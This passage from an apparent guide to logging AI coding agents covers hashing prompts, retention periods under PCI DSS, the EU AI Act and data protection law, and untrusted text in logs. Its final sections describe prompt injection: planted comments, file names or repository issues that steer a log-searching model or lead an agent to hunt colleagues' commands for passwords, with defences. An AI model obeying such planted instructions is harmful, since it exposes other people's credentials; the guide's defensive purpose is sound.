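To avoid collecting every prompt, a company can leave the text in the session transcript on Dana's laptop and record only a keyed hash in the log. When an alert fires, the analyst retrieves the transcript, and the collector's operator hashes the prompt again and compares the two values. A match shows that nobody has edited the prompt since the agent received it. The collector has to receive the prompt to hash it, but doesn't have to store it.

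This approach fails if someone deletes the transcript or the agent automatically removes old ones, so it suits a company that investigates alerts within days. A company that expects to investigate months later has more reason to keep prompts centrally, with tighter access and an earlier deletion date than the rest of the log.

### How long to keep it

First-occurrence rules and investigations of delayed thefts both need some history, but different fields can be kept for different lengths of time. A company could delete prompts after 30 days and full commands after 90, and keep the time, user, program and credential path for a year.

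Legal and contractual duties can set a minimum for some systems:

- **Payment cards:** PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires 12 months of audit logs for systems within its scope, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis. It would cover an agent that works on those systems.
- **High-risk AI in the EU:** the AI Act will require companies that use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months once those rules apply. A coding agent on a laptop wouldn't normally count as high-risk.
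- **Lawsuits:** a company that expects one may have to stop deleting relevant records, whatever its usual schedule.

EU data protection law sets no fixed retention period, but it allows a company to keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires. A blanket rule to keep everything for years in case it is needed would be hard to defend. A company that uses write-once storage has to choose the retention period in advance, because it can't shorten it later. If it stores prompts separately from the other fields, it can set a different period for each.

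### Untrusted text in the log

Planted text can mislead a language model that helps search the log, just as it can mislead a triage agent. Leaving prompts and tool results out of the log doesn't remove the risk. The planted issue could lead Dana's agent to run a command that ends with a comment addressed to the model, and the log would record that comment as part of the command. File and branch names can contain similar messages.

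WorkOS's console uses a model to query the log and cite the events behind each answer, and it treats the text of every event as untrusted data. Labelling the text as untrusted helps, but limiting the model's access is more reliable. The model can search a copy of the events for one case, without a network connection or permission to close alerts. The analyst can then check its answer against the events it cites.

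WorkOS also supplies a tool that lets Claude Code query the audit log from a developer's laptop. Unless the company limits that tool to the developer's own events, an attacker could plant instructions in a repository for Dana's agent to search her colleagues' commands for passwords. Most developers don't need the tool for their work, so a company can reserve it for investigators.
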